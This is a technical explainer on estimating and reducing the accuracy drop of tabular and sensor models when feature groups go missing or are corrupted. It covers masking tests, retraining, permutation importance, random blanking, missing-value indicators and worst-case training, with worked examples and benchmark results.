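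For silent corruption, the same formula gives a different answer for each kind of wrong value. The error is 2.25 if each customer receives another customer's *v*, 4.25 if a bug reverses the sign of *v*, 101.25 if *v* gets stuck at 10, and about 9,800 if a change of units multiplies *v* by 100. Developers can calculate the error for any corruption they can describe, but they can't list every corruption in advance. The error also has no maximum unless there is a limit on the values the model accepts. A later section considers models that come with a bound on the worst-case error.

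*Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which tests models that take text, images and sound, found that the damage depends heavily on the kind of corruption. For images and sound, a few severe kinds, such as adding noise or removing the input, caused most of the damage, which looked mild when averaged over all kinds. But when the researchers repeated the same corruption with three random variants, the worst result was at most about two percentage points below the average. Testing a specific corruption can therefore be quite informative about its effect.

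The claim is right only in that a fallback needs just one score, which covers every way the group can fail, including ways nobody has thought of. A main model needs a separate measurement for each fill-in value and each corruption. But a system that detects the failure and can switch to the fallback could just as well replace the failed group's values with a fixed fill-in value. The main model's drop would then be the one developers measured beforehand.

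Until the system detects the failure, the drop is hard to foresee and a fallback does not reduce it, but robustness training might. With *v* stuck at 3, the model trained on blanks has an error of 3.18 instead of 10.25, although its developers never trained it for stuck values.

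## How can the drop be estimated before anything fails?

Developers can estimate the drop by simulating the loss of a feature group in held-out cases and scoring the model on them. They can also retrain the model without the group, shuffle the group's values among cases, or train a second model to predict the first model's score. These methods don't all estimate the same quantity. The table shows results for three of them, including two kinds of shuffling, on the main model in the two-input example, where *u* and *v* have a correlation of 0.8 and the error on complete data is 0.25.

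| What developers do with *v* | Error | Increase | What the increase measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with 0, as the server would | 1.25 | 1.00 | Total drop of this model in this outage |
| Retrain the model without it | 0.61 | 0.36 | Unavoidable loss |
| Shuffle it among all cases | 2.25 | 2.00 | How much this model relies on *v* |
| Shuffle it among cases with the same *u* | 0.97 | 0.72 | How much this model relies on what only *v* reveals |

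If the server fills in 0 during an outage, the drop will be 1.00. A forecast based on the ordinary shuffling result would be twice that, and one based on the retraining result would be about a third of it.

### The masking test

In a masking test, developers remove a feature group from held-out data exactly as an outage would, then measure how much worse the trained model performs. For the fraud model, they take past payments that were not used to fit it and overwrite the twelve bank columns with whatever the server supplies when the call to the bank times out. They score the model on both the original and the altered rows. The difference is the total drop, including both unavoidable and excess loss, for that model and that type of failure. The test requires no retraining and takes little more computation than scoring the payments twice.

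The hard part is reproducing the outage exactly. The safest way is to make the call fail in a copy of the live system and let the ordinary code fill in the values. A developer who edits the columns by hand may leave a field empty where the server would insert a default, or miss a column that other code computes from the balance. Such mistakes can change the measured accuracy a lot. In *TabFSBench*, the benchmark of models that lose features, a standard neural network missing half of its features had an accuracy of 0.803 with averages filled in, 0.639 with the network's default method (zeros, for most neural networks), and 0.585 with random values.

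Developers should mask data only in the rows that a failure would affect. If one bank's interface fails, only that bank's customers lose their data, so developers should mask it only for those customers' payments and compare the result with the normal score for the same payments. To estimate the drop from stale values, they can replace each balance with the one logged an hour, a day or a week earlier and measure the drop for each age.

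Developers can use the bootstrap for measures that have no simple formula for the margin of error. They draw a new sample of the same size from the held-out payments, allowing repeats, and calculate the drop on it. They do this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

### Retraining without the group

To estimate the unavoidable loss, developers retrain the model without the group, as they would for a fallback, and compare its score with the main model's. They should fit both models with equal care. Subtracting this estimate from the drop measured by masking leaves the excess loss, which is the most that a better fill-in value or robustness training could recover. If the unavoidable loss alone is more than the company can tolerate, no change to the model will be enough, and the company needs another source for the same information.

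The estimate is exact only if both models are the best possible ones for their inputs. Otherwise

estimated loss = unavoidable loss + shortfall of the retrained model − shortfall of the main model

where a shortfall is how much worse a model does than the best possible model with the same inputs. A main model that makes poor use of the group will therefore make the unavoidable loss look too small. The estimate can even be negative, as with the kidney-injury network that scored slightly better without the time of day.

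Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, show how to compute a confidence interval for the unavoidable loss. They define a feature group's importance as the difference in performance between the best possible prediction function that uses all the features and the best one that ignores the group. Their method covers accuracy, AUC, and measures based on squared error or on the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

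Developers split the data into, for example, five parts. They fit two models on four of the parts, one with the feature group and one without it, and score both on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served once as the test data, then average the five differences in score. They calculate the interval from how much the difference varies from case to case. Scoring each model only on cases that were not used to fit it lets developers use very flexible models, which might otherwise look better than they are.

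The interval is valid only if each fitted model's distance from the best possible model shrinks by more than half when the number of cases grows sixteenfold. Developers can't observe that distance directly, so the interval may be too optimistic if they have little data or have chosen an unsuitable type of model.

The method also fails when a group adds nothing. The best function with the group is then the same as the best one without it, so the estimated difference and its estimated margin of error both shrink towards zero, and the interval no longer contains the true value 95% of the time. Williamson and colleagues solve this by estimating the score with the group on one half of the data and the score without it on the other half, which widens the interval. In the earlier example, where the main model was right on 88% of 10,000 cases and the fallback on 86%, the margin around the 2-point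 difference would grow from about 0.5 to 1.3 points.

A narrow interval around a small unavoidable loss suggests that a fallback model could lose little. But none of these estimates measures the loss of the main model, which may be far larger when the server replaces missing features with zeros.

### Shuffling a group's values

In 2001, Leo Breiman introduced the shuffling method that Fisher and colleagues later used. He used it to measure how important each feature is to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. For the fraud model, developers would shuffle the twelve bank columns together and record how much the score falls. Shuffling is popular because it works with any model and needs no retraining or fill-in value.

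It measures how much a model relies on a group, which is different from how much loss is unavoidable without the group. In the earlier example of identical inputs, equally good models relied on *v* to very different degrees, although the unavoidable loss was zero.

Shuffling can mislead even as a measure of reliance. Hooker and Mentch (2019) explain in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that it creates combinations of inputs that never occur. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. In the fraud example, a payment might come from a bank account that was opened last week but has a three-year payment record. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's predictions for them are largely arbitrary.

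Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked these two above three others that had the same effect on the outcome, and often above a feature with a 20% larger effect. Linear models ranked all the features correctly because they extend the same straight line to cases unlike any in the training data.

Linear models still don't give the drop. Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling a feature raises the squared error by twice the feature's variance times its squared weight. Filling in the average raises it by half as much, which is why the table has 2.00 for shuffling and 1.00 for zeros.

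A masking test can also produce odd combinations, such as an average balance for a very unusual customer. But the server will create the same combinations during the outage, so the operators need to know how the model responds to them. Shuffling is the right test for a bug that mixes up customers' bank records, because it reproduces that failure.

Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining without the feature or shuffling it only among similar cases. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also reject unrestricted shuffling and propose versions that reduce or eliminate the impossible combinations. Restricting the shuffling makes it a better measure of importance, but it still doesn't predict how much an outage would raise the error. In the two-input example, shuffling *v* among cases with the same *u* raises the error by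 0.72, exactly twice the unavoidable loss, while the outage would raise it by 1.00.

### Learning the drop from simulated failures

A masking test covers one failure at a time. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Machine Learning Models* (Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to estimate how much a model's performance has changed on new data whose outcomes are still unknown. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020) presents a fuller version. Developers write code that produces typical data errors, then use these errors to train a second model, the performance predictor, to estimate the first model's score.

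For the fraud model, the developers might make a thousand damaged copies of the held-out payments, some with blank bank columns, some with old balances and others with amounts in the wrong currency. The share of damaged rows would vary between copies. The developers know the outcomes of these payments, so they can calculate the fraud model's actual score on every copy. They then fit the predictor to estimate that score from something they could also observe in live use, such as the distribution of the fraud model's outputs.

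Before anything fails, the thousand scores show how the drop grows as more rows or columns break. The predictor is mainly for use during a failure, which the section on real outages covers. According to *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data*, it reliably predicts performance "in the majority of cases" and does better than several simpler methods, even for errors that the developers did not specify. But an operator can't tell whether the next failure will be one of those cases.

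Some failures cannot be detected from the outputs. In the two-input example, setting *v* to 0 reduces the variance of the main model's predictions from 3.6 to 1, a change that a predictor could easily learn to recognise. But if a bug gives every customer another customer's *u* and *v* together, the predictions have exactly the same distribution as before, while the error rises from 0.25 to 7.45.

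### What happens to real models when features disappear?

*TabFSBench* is the broadest published set of masking tests for tabular data. It covers 12 data sets, with 150 to about 84,000 rows and 4 to 54 features. The outcome is yes-or-no in four data sets, one of several classes in four, and a number in four. The 24 models include three based on decision trees, 18 neural networks, and three large language models that read each row as text. The researchers trained every model on all the features, then removed some features from the test data. They replaced missing numbers with the feature's average in the training data and missing categories with the most common one.

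Features were removed one at a time, either from most to least relevant, from least to most relevant, or at random. The table gives results for random removal on the four data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. Losses are shares of each model's original accuracy, so a 7.6% loss for a model that starts at 84% is about 6.4 percentage points.

| Model | Rank of 24, all features | Rank, 40% missing | Accuracy lost, 20% missing | Accuracy lost, 40% missing |
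|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA (neural network) | 1 | 24 | 16.1% | 27.1% |
| CatBoost (trees) | 2 | 4 | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| XGBoost (trees) | 3 | 23 | 7.6% | 21.8% |
| TabLLM (language model) | 9 | 3 | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| MLP (standard neural network) | 13 | 7 | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| NODE (neural network) | 22 | 20 | 0.9% | 3.1% |

*TabFSBench* reports that models that do better with all features also tend to do better when some are missing. The table shows that this trend is unreliable for choosing a single model. The best model with all features becomes the worst with 40% missing, and XGBoost falls from third to 23rd, while the otherwise similar CatBoost stays near the top.

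NODE loses the least of these models partly because its performance with every feature is already close to its performance with none. On a data set of 1,000 loan applicants, its accuracy was 0.693 with every feature and 0.695 with none, when it could only give everyone the same answer. Its AUC fell from 0.644 to 0.5, so the features had helped it rank applicants even though they had not improved its accuracy. A masking test that used only accuracy would not have shown this drop.

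The same researchers later tested TabPFN v2, a neural network pre-trained on artificial tables. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's accuracy fell by 4.3% with 20% of the features missing and by 12.7% with 40% missing, losses between those of CatBoost and XGBoost. The paper's table appears to subtract these relative losses from the original accuracies as if they were percentage points, so the accuracies it lists after removal are probably slightly wrong.

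The consistent gap between *TabFSBench*'s original and retrained models is good evidence that excess loss is common in tabular models. But the benchmark shows this gap only in a chart, so it is hard to tell how much of each model's drop was avoidable.

### Can correlations replace the test?

One way to estimate the drop from the data alone is to add up the removed features' correlations with the outcome. *TabFSBench* compared this sum with the loss in performance and found a correlation of 0.74 over all the data sets.

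A correlation of 0.74 means that a straight line accounts for 0.74², or about 55%, of the variation in the losses. Predictions from that line are typically off by about 67% as much as if we always guessed the average loss. If the losses had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the predictions would typically be off by about 6.7 points. Part of the correlation arises because removing more features increases both the sum and the loss.

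The sum is even less informative about a single model, because it is the same for every model. In the table above, XGBoost and NODE were missing the same features, but XGBoost lost eight times as much accuracy. The sum also ignores nonlinear effects and interactions between features.

Developers can use correlations between features and the outcome to decide which groups to test first, but not to predict how much a particular model will lose. In a data set about electricity prices in New South Wales, one of the eight features had a correlation of −0.006 with the outcome and another had a correlation of 0.334. XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.913 to 0.818 without the nearly uncorrelated feature, but only to 0.911 without the other. The standard neural network lost more without the correlated feature. Its AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.834 without that feature and to 0.844 without the nearly uncorrelated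 one.

The benchmark's averages are also a poor guide to how much a model loses when a whole supplier fails. Random removal usually leaves some features with similar information to the missing ones. On a data set with 118 features, used to predict whether two business listings refer to the same place, XGBoost's accuracy fell only from 0.974 to 0.967 when half the features were missing. On the electricity data, which has eight features, losing half reduced accuracy from 0.839 to 0.579. When a supplier fails, related features disappear together, so even a model with hundreds of features may lose all its information about a customer's bank account.

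### Why the drops for single groups do not add up

Suppose the bank and the payment-history firm both report whether an account is new, which was the only useful fact in the earlier example of new and old accounts. If only one source fails, the best possible model can get that fact from the other, so its error doesn't rise. If both fail, its mean squared error rises by 0.01. Developers who removed one group at a time would conclude that neither matters.

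The sum can also be too high. The table shows the unavoidable loss in the two-input example for three correlations between *u* and *v*.

| Correlation | Loss without *v* | Loss without *u* | Sum | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 3.60 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The losses add up only when the inputs are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.8, each input largely makes up for the other when only one is missing, so the loss from missing both is five times the sum of the separate losses. With a correlation of −0.8, *u* and *v* mostly cancel out in the outcome, so missing one is nearly as bad as missing both.

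For a model in use, losing more features can undo some of the harm from the first loss. On *TabFSBench*'s heart-disease data, CatBoost's accuracy was 0.879 with all 11 features and 0.663 without the one most correlated with the outcome. Removing the next most correlated feature made no difference, but accuracy rose to 0.730 after a third was removed and to 0.779 after a fourth. The data set has only 918 patients, so small differences mean little, but a recovery of almost 12 points is probably not chance.

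Losing a second feature can lower the error, as the weights (5, −3) from the previous section show. When *u* and *v* are identical, the two large weights partly cancel, so losing *v* alone raises the error from 0.25 to 9.25. If *u* becomes 0 too, the model always predicts 0 and the error falls to 4.25.

Developers therefore have to test combinations of groups directly. Three groups have seven combinations and ten have 1,023, but testing all 1,023 is still practical for a fast model because masking doesn't require retraining.

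### A procedure for developers

A masking test describes the model that developers tested, and they may replace that model tomorrow. To find out how much the drop might change, they can train several versions that differ only in the random seed and test them all on the same cases. If the drops roughly follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the next version's drop is

average drop ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

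where *k* is the number of versions, *s* is the standard deviation of their drops and *t* is a standard value that depends on *k* (2.78 for five versions and 4.30 for three). If five versions lose 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 1.4 and 2.0 points, the average is 1.6 and *s* is 0.34, so the next version should lose between 0.6 and 2.6 points. With only three versions, the margin would be about five times *s* instead of three. This interval doesn't include the error from having a limited number of test cases, which developers should report separately.

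The whole procedure might look like this:

1. List the ways each group can fail and what the model would receive each time, such as a default after a timeout, a balance from last week, or an amount in the wrong unit. Add combinations of groups, starting with those that share a cause, such as two suppliers that use the same cloud provider.
2. Cause each failure in a copy of the live system and run held-out cases through it, using only the customers whom the failure would affect.
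3. Score the main model on the same cases with and without the failure, using the measure that matters to the business, and calculate an interval for the drop.
4. Score a model retrained without the failed groups on the same cases. If it does much better than the main model, use it as a fallback, change the fill-in value or train the main model for the failure. If both do badly, look for another source of data.
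5. Repeat the tests on several training runs to see how much the drop varies, and again on each new model before deploying it.
6. Store the results with the model, so that whoever responds to an outage can look up the expected drop.

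## How does training for missing inputs work, and how well does it hold up?

If a masking test shows a large excess loss, developers can retrain the main model to cope without the missing group. The most common method is to delete inputs from the training data at random. Developers can also flag missing inputs for the model, give absent sources less weight, or penalise the model for relying on inputs that are often missing. In published tests, these methods remove much of the excess loss, but mainly for failures like those in the training data.

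### Blanking inputs at random

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, treated missing inputs as a game against an opponent who deletes the most useful inputs from each example, up to a fixed number. They prepared for the worst case because developers can't know which inputs will disappear, and random deletion may not resemble real failures. Most later work trains for the average case instead. The next section covers worst-case methods.

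van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, give each input *d* a blanking rate *q*<sub>d</sub>, which is the chance that training sets it to zero. The simplest version makes many copies of each training case, blanks inputs at random in each copy, and fits the model to all of them. With ever more copies, this amounts to minimising

training loss = (1/*N*) × sum over cases of E[loss(*f*(blanked inputs), *y*)]

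where *N* is the number of training cases, *f* is the model, *y* is the outcome and E is the average over all the ways the inputs could be blanked. Developers of neural networks usually approximate this average by drawing a new random blanking each time training returns to a case.

For a linear model with squared error, developers can calculate the average exactly. If *x*<sub>d</sub> is an input and *w*<sub>d</sub> its weight, the expected loss on one case is

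(*y* − sum of (1 − *q*<sub>d</sub>)*w*<sub>d</sub>*x*<sub>d</sub>)² + sum of *q*<sub>d</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>d</sub>)*w*<sub>d</sub>²*x*<sub>d</sub>²

The first term is the squared error of the average prediction. The second measures how much the prediction varies depending on which inputs are missing. This second term grows with the square of each weight, so training favours several small weights over one large one.

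Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation*, applied the same idea to support vector machines, a type of classifier. They deleted random pixels from images of handwritten digits and found that, when more than 10% of the pixels were missing, the linear classifier trained with blanking made fewer errors than an ordinary one or Globerson and Roweis's worst-case version.

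This test favoured blanking in two ways. The pixels were removed at random, which is the failure that blanking simulates. The researchers also chose the blanking rate separately for each level of deletion, using validation images with the same share of pixels missing. An operator could do that only by knowing in advance what share of the inputs would be missing.

### Choosing the blanking rate

Van der Maaten and colleagues suggest measuring how often each input is missing in live use and blanking it at that rate during training. If failures affect requests at random, the training loss equals the expected loss over all live requests. But this gives the model hardly any protection against a rare outage.

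In the earlier example of new accounts (half of the total, with 30% fraud) and old ones (10% fraud), the server fills in "not new" during an outage. Suppose developers do the same to a random share *q* of the training rows. The rows marked "not new" then contain all of the old accounts and some of the new ones, so the best prediction for them is

(0.1 + 0.3*q*) / (1 + *q*)

| Share of training rows blanked | Prediction for "not new" | Mean squared error with bank data | Mean squared error in an outage |
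|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.1500 | 0.1700 |
| 0.48% | 0.101 | 0.1500 | 0.1698 |
| 20% | 0.133 | 0.1506 | 0.1644 |
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.1522 | 0.1611 |
| 80% | 0.189 | 0.1540 | 0.1601 |

The second row of the table uses the share of calls to British banks that failed in September 2026. Blanking training rows at that rate barely changes the error during outages. Blanking 20% of them removes more than half of the excess loss (the fallback's error is 0.16), but adds about 0.0006 to the error on ordinary requests. The average error across all requests therefore falls only if outages affect more than about 9% of them.

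A company might still choose a blanking rate of 20%, because losses during outages may be larger than outages' share of requests suggests, particularly if fraudsters notice that the bank data are down. The right rate therefore depends on how much ordinary performance the company is willing to give up for protection, and can't be determined from the measured failure rate alone.

### Blanking whole groups

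Blanking each column separately almost never simulates losing a supplier. If training blanks each of the twelve bank columns 20% of the time, all twelve are blank in about one row in 244 million, so the model can nearly always use some of the bank data.

Separate blanking can also encourage the wrong kind of caution. Suppose two bank columns always contain the same value. Splitting one weight equally between them halves their contribution to the second term of the formula above. This helps if one column breaks, but it does nothing if the bank's interface fails. If training blanks all the bank's columns together, their part of the second term becomes

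*q*(1 − *q*) × (sum of *w*<sub>d</sub>*x*<sub>d</sub> over the bank's columns)²

This depends only on the group's total contribution, so splitting the weight within the group doesn't help, and training encourages the model to rely more on the other suppliers.

Real instruments sometimes fail together. Gupta (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, examined 300 runs of MAST, a British experimental fusion device. Two of its instruments start recording on the same trigger, and in every run they were missing the same share of data, to four decimal places.

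In *Robust Collaborative Inference with Vertically Split Data Over Dynamic Device Environments* (2023), Ganguli, Zhou and colleagues tested group blanking on images split among several devices, each holding one patch. They trained a model with 30% of the devices blanked at random, then made half of the communication links fail. Its accuracy on handwritten digits was 0.488, compared with 0.294 for a model trained without blanking. On a set of small photographs, the figures were 0.263 and 0.181. Both data sets have ten classes, so guessing would score about 0.1.

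Blanking helped, but the model still got most of the images wrong. Changing the system's design helped more. When every device collected patches from the others, made its own prediction and shared it, accuracy on the digits was 0.847 without blanking, and blanking links during training raised it to 0.975.

### Telling the model what is missing

The trade-off in the table arises because the model can't distinguish a real "not new" from a blank. Developers can fix this with a missing-input indicator, an extra input that is 1 when the group is absent and 0 otherwise. A flexible model can then predict 0.3 for new accounts, 0.1 for old ones and 0.2 when the bank data are missing. Its error is 0.15 normally and 0.16 in an outage, the lowest possible in both cases. The indicator works at any blanking rate above zero if there are enough blanked rows to learn from.

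The model must be able to use its other inputs differently when the indicator is 1. In the earlier two-input example, the right response to a missing input is to put more weight on the remaining one. A linear model can't do this and gains nothing from the indicator, which can only add a constant to the prediction. Decision trees and neural networks can learn to rely more on the remaining input.

In *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025) explain that a model can make the best possible predictions from the observed values and missingness indicators alone, without estimating the missing values, as long as inputs go missing in the same way as in the training data. But they warn that indicators can double the number of inputs, make a model harder to interpret and introduce misleading correlations.

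A misleading correlation could do harm in an outage. Suppose the training data lack bank data only for customers whose bank the company can't connect to, and 30% of those customers' payments are fraudulent. The model learns to predict 0.3 whenever the indicator is 1. When an interface fails for everyone else, the model predicts 0.3 for them too, although only 20% of their payments are fraudulent. The error is 0.17, the same as from filling in "not new" without training for missing inputs.

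Developers can avoid this by using separate indicators for "never connected" and "call failed", and by blanking some ordinary rows to train the model on failed calls. Indicators don't help with silent corruption, because the system still records the data as present.

### Giving absent sources less weight

With an indicator, the model has to learn how to respond to a missing source, while gating builds part of that response into the model's structure. A separate small network processes each source, and a gate controls how much each source contributes to the prediction.

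Ahmed (2026), in *Calibration-First Cross-Cohort Multimodal Temporal Learning for Transferable Asthma-Risk Forecasting*, describes a gate for data from sources such as inhalers, wearable devices and air-quality sensors. It calculates a score *g* for each source from the small network's output, the share of values present, the time since the last reading and how much the readings vary. The weight of source *m* is

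exp(*g*<sub>m</sub>) / sum of exp(*g*<sub>j</sub>) over the sources that are present

and an absent source gets a weight of zero. If the three groups in the fraud example had equal scores, each would have a weight of 1/3. Without the bank data, the other two would each have 1/2.

Because the score depends on the age of the data, a gate can also learn to give less weight to a stale balance, which a simple indicator would mark as present. But the gate can't recover lost information, and it could still give full weight to wrong values that arrive on time.

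There is little evidence so far that gating improves predictions. Ahmed tested the model on simulated, incomplete records of 200 asthma patients. Its PR-AUC was 0.224, lower than the 0.240 for a Transformer without the gate. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones left the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities at 0.098. A gate might help more when a whole source disappears, but these averages are not evidence that it would.

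### Avoiding inputs that are often missing

Stempfle and colleagues train models to need missing values as rarely as possible. Their objective is to minimise

average loss + *α* × share of cases in which the model needs a missing value

where developers choose *α* to set how strongly to discourage this. A decision tree needs an input only if it appears on the path that the case follows, so a tree can ask for an input in some cases and ignore it in others.

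Ordinary tree-building programs repeatedly choose the question that best separates the outcomes. The modified version penalizes each candidate question by *α* times the share of cases at that point in the tree that are missing the answer. If *α* is 0.1 and 77% of the patients at some point have no brain scan, a question about the scan gets a penalty of 0.077. The program will then choose that question only if it separates the outcomes much better than the others do.

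These figures match an example in which the researchers built trees to diagnose cognitive impairment. The ordinary tree first splits patients by hippocampus size on an MRI scan, which 77% of patients lack, and has an AUC of 0.74. The modified tree first splits patients by age, then by their score on a short memory and thinking test, and uses the scan only for older patients who did badly on that test. All of those patients had scans, so the tree never needs a value that is missing, and its AUC is 0.73.

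The method also worked on larger models. On data about patients with suspected dementia, modifying a random forest reduced the share of cases in which it needed a missing value from 66% to 3%, and the AUC rose from 0.750 to 0.780. On a credit-risk data set, which is closer to the fraud example, the penalty reduced this share from 75% to 6% for logistic regression, but the AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.758. The researchers had accepted some loss by choosing the model that needed missing values least often among those with at least 95% of the best AUC.

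This approach suits data with regular gaps, such as tests that doctors order only for certain patients. It helps much less in a new outage, and Stempfle and colleagues warn that performance may suffer if inputs go missing in a different way than before. If the hospital's scan archive failed, the modified tree would lack an input it needs for about 12% of patients. The ordinary tree would lose scans it previously had for 23%, so the method roughly halves the share of patients affected.

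In the fraud example, every training row includes the bank data, so the penalty is zero and the tree can rely on that data as much as before. Developers could blank the bank data in a random 20% of rows, but then the tree cannot use the other inputs to tell which payments lack it. A tree that uses the bank data for 60% of payments would find it missing when needed for 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of all payments. The tree can reduce this share only by using the bank data for fewer payments, and with a large enough *α* it stops using the bank data altogether and becomes a fallback model.

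### The damage depends on the group and the model

Gupta's tests show roughly how much error there is for training to fix. Four models predicted the electric current in the fusion device's plasma a tenth of a second ahead, using 18 signals. Gupta trained them on 200 runs of the device without simulated failures, then replaced whole groups of signals with zeros on 50 other runs. The score is the root mean squared error divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, so lower is better and always predicting the average scores 1.

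Losing the magnetic pickup coils raised this error by 26.2% for an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time. That is a 59% rise in mean squared error (1.262² ≈ 1.59). XGBoost's error rose by 18.4% without the instruments for density and light emission, and by 20.2% without the X-ray cameras. The errors of a convolutional network and a Transformer barely changed when any of these groups failed, and some fell slightly.

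Other failures hurt the convolutional network and the Transformer badly. Without the currents in the control coils, the error rose by 46.9% for the convolutional network and 36.0% for the Transformer. Without past readings of the plasma current, it rose by 27.7% for the convolutional network, 72.7% for XGBoost, 89.1% for the Transformer and 139.8% for the LSTM. The LSTM's error went from 0.50 to 1.19, worse than always predicting the average. Most of that increase was avoidable, since the convolutional network's error was only 0.67 without the same readings.

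Gupta suggests that the models coped well without the density, light and X-ray instruments because data from those instruments were often missing in training. This may partly explain the result for the density and light instruments, whose data were missing about 15% of the time. But the X-ray data were missing only 1.9% of the time, so perhaps these instruments add little to a forecast of the current. Retraining without them would distinguish the two explanations. Gupta trained each model only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

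Some of the damage could be fixed without retraining. When half of all individual readings were missing at random, filling the gaps with zeros raised the LSTM's error by 57%, but repeating the last valid reading eliminated almost all of the increase. A better fill-in value is therefore worth trying before retraining.

The best fill-in value can depend on the measure, too. When the last half of each window of readings was missing, filling in averages instead of zeros raised the LSTM's error from 1.55 to 1.88. But in a similar test with the last quarter missing, the LSTM raised an alarm for all 50 plasma collapses with averages and for none with zeros. Every run in that test ended in a collapse, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and a model that always raised the alarm would have scored just as well.

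### Failures worse than those in training

In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, Kurosawa (2026) tested whether blanking still helps when a failure is more severe than most of the training examples. The task was to detect events such as small earthquakes and machine faults from eight channels of sensor data. During training, Kurosawa blanked each channel with a probability of 0.2 but always kept at least one. The networks included Cephalon, a design with several parallel branches, and three standard ones. With all sensors working and no added noise, each had an AUC of at least 0.99.

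| Network | AUC, 4 of 8 sensors lost | AUC, 7 of 8 sensors lost | AUC, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cephalon without blanking | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.603 |
| Cephalon | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.899 |
| Simple convolutional network | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.502 |
| Small Transformer | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.698 |

Blanking removed almost all of Cephalon's performance drop when four sensors were lost, but very little of the drop when seven were lost. It did not measurably reduce performance when every sensor worked. The blanking rate probably explains part of the difference between losing four sensors and losing seven. At a rate of 0.2, about 4.6% of training examples have exactly four blank channels, but only 0.008% have seven. One pass through roughly 20,000 training examples therefore includes about 900 with four blank channels and fewer than two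 with seven.

Kurosawa cautions that any model has very little to work with when only one sensor remains. But the temporal convolutional network, trained the same way, still had an AUC of 0.750, so at least 0.164 of Cephalon's 0.414 drop was excess loss.

Cephalon and the simple convolutional network lost almost the same amount with four sensors missing, 0.018 and 0.013, but lost 0.414 and 0.255 with seven missing. A masking test with only four sensors missing would not have revealed this.

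The ranking reversed under noise. In the last column, every sensor works, but random noise about three times as powerful as the signal hides the events. None of the networks trained on added noise, but blanking still raised Cephalon's AUC from 0.603 to 0.899, so training for missing inputs can also protect against corrupted ones. The two convolutional networks, which had the same training, coped best with lost sensors but did little better than guessing under noise. An operator could not have predicted this from their performance with missing sensors.

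Developers who expect severe failures could first choose how many channels to blank in each training example, with every number from zero to seven equally likely, and then choose which channels at random. One example in eight would then have seven blank channels. Kurosawa didn't test this, and it might reduce accuracy when all the sensors work.

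## Can a model trained for missing inputs carry a bound on its loss?

Random blanking reduces the average loss over many missing patterns, or combinations of absent inputs. A rare pattern can still cause a large loss, as when Kurosawa's network was missing seven of its eight sensors. Developers can instead train against the most damaging pattern, which gives an estimate of the largest loss. They can also have several models with different inputs vote, which gives a proven limit on how many predictions a corrupted feature group can change.

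### Training for the worst pattern

Worst-case training chooses the weights that make the largest loss as small as possible:

minimise, over the weights, the maximum of (average loss under pattern *m*), over all patterns *m* with at most *γ* inputs missing

The limit *γ* stops developers from preparing for the loss of every input at once. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) credits Bertsimas and Sim with this kind of "budget of uncertainty", which caps how many of a problem's parameters can differ from their expected values. The budget can count feature groups instead of single inputs. Globerson and Roweis let an imaginary opponent delete different inputs from each example, but here the same inputs are missing from every example, which is closer to an outage.

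In the two-input example, suppose that either *u* or *v* may fail, but not both, and that the server fills in 0 for the missing one. Protecting against this means raising both weights above 1, which helps when one input is missing, because the other has to make up for it, but makes the predictions too large when both arrive. At a weight of 1.38 on each input, the error is 0.78 in all three patterns, and any change to the weights would raise the error in at least one of them.

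| Model | Both arrive | *v* missing | *u* missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model (weights 1 and 1) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Worst-case training (1.38 and 1.38) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Weights that change with the pattern | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The worst-case model has a known maximum error, but its error on complete data is three times the main model's. Its average error is lower only if an input is missing from more than 53% of requests.

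### Weights that change with the pattern

The model in the last row of the table avoids this drawback by using different weights for each pattern. It gives each input a weight of 1 when both arrive, and gives the remaining input a weight of 1.8 when the other is missing. *Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness* (2026) gives the general rule for two such inputs. If their ordinary weights are *β*₁ and *β*₂ and their correlation is *ρ*, the weight on the first should become *β*₁ + *ρβ*₂ when the second is missing. A model with the same weight on the first input in both patterns can't generally follow this rule.

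Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2024), in *Adaptive Optimization for Prediction with Missing Data*, extend the idea to many inputs. In the simplest adaptive version, each missing input adds a fixed correction to the weights of the others:

weight on input *j* = *w*<sub>j</sub> + sum of *W*<sub>jk</sub> over the missing inputs *k*

Developers can fit this with ordinary linear regression. For every pair of inputs *j* and *k*, they add a column that equals the value of *j* when *k* is missing and 0 otherwise. With 24 inputs, the model has 24 + 24² = 600 coefficients. A separate linear model for every pattern would need about 403 million.

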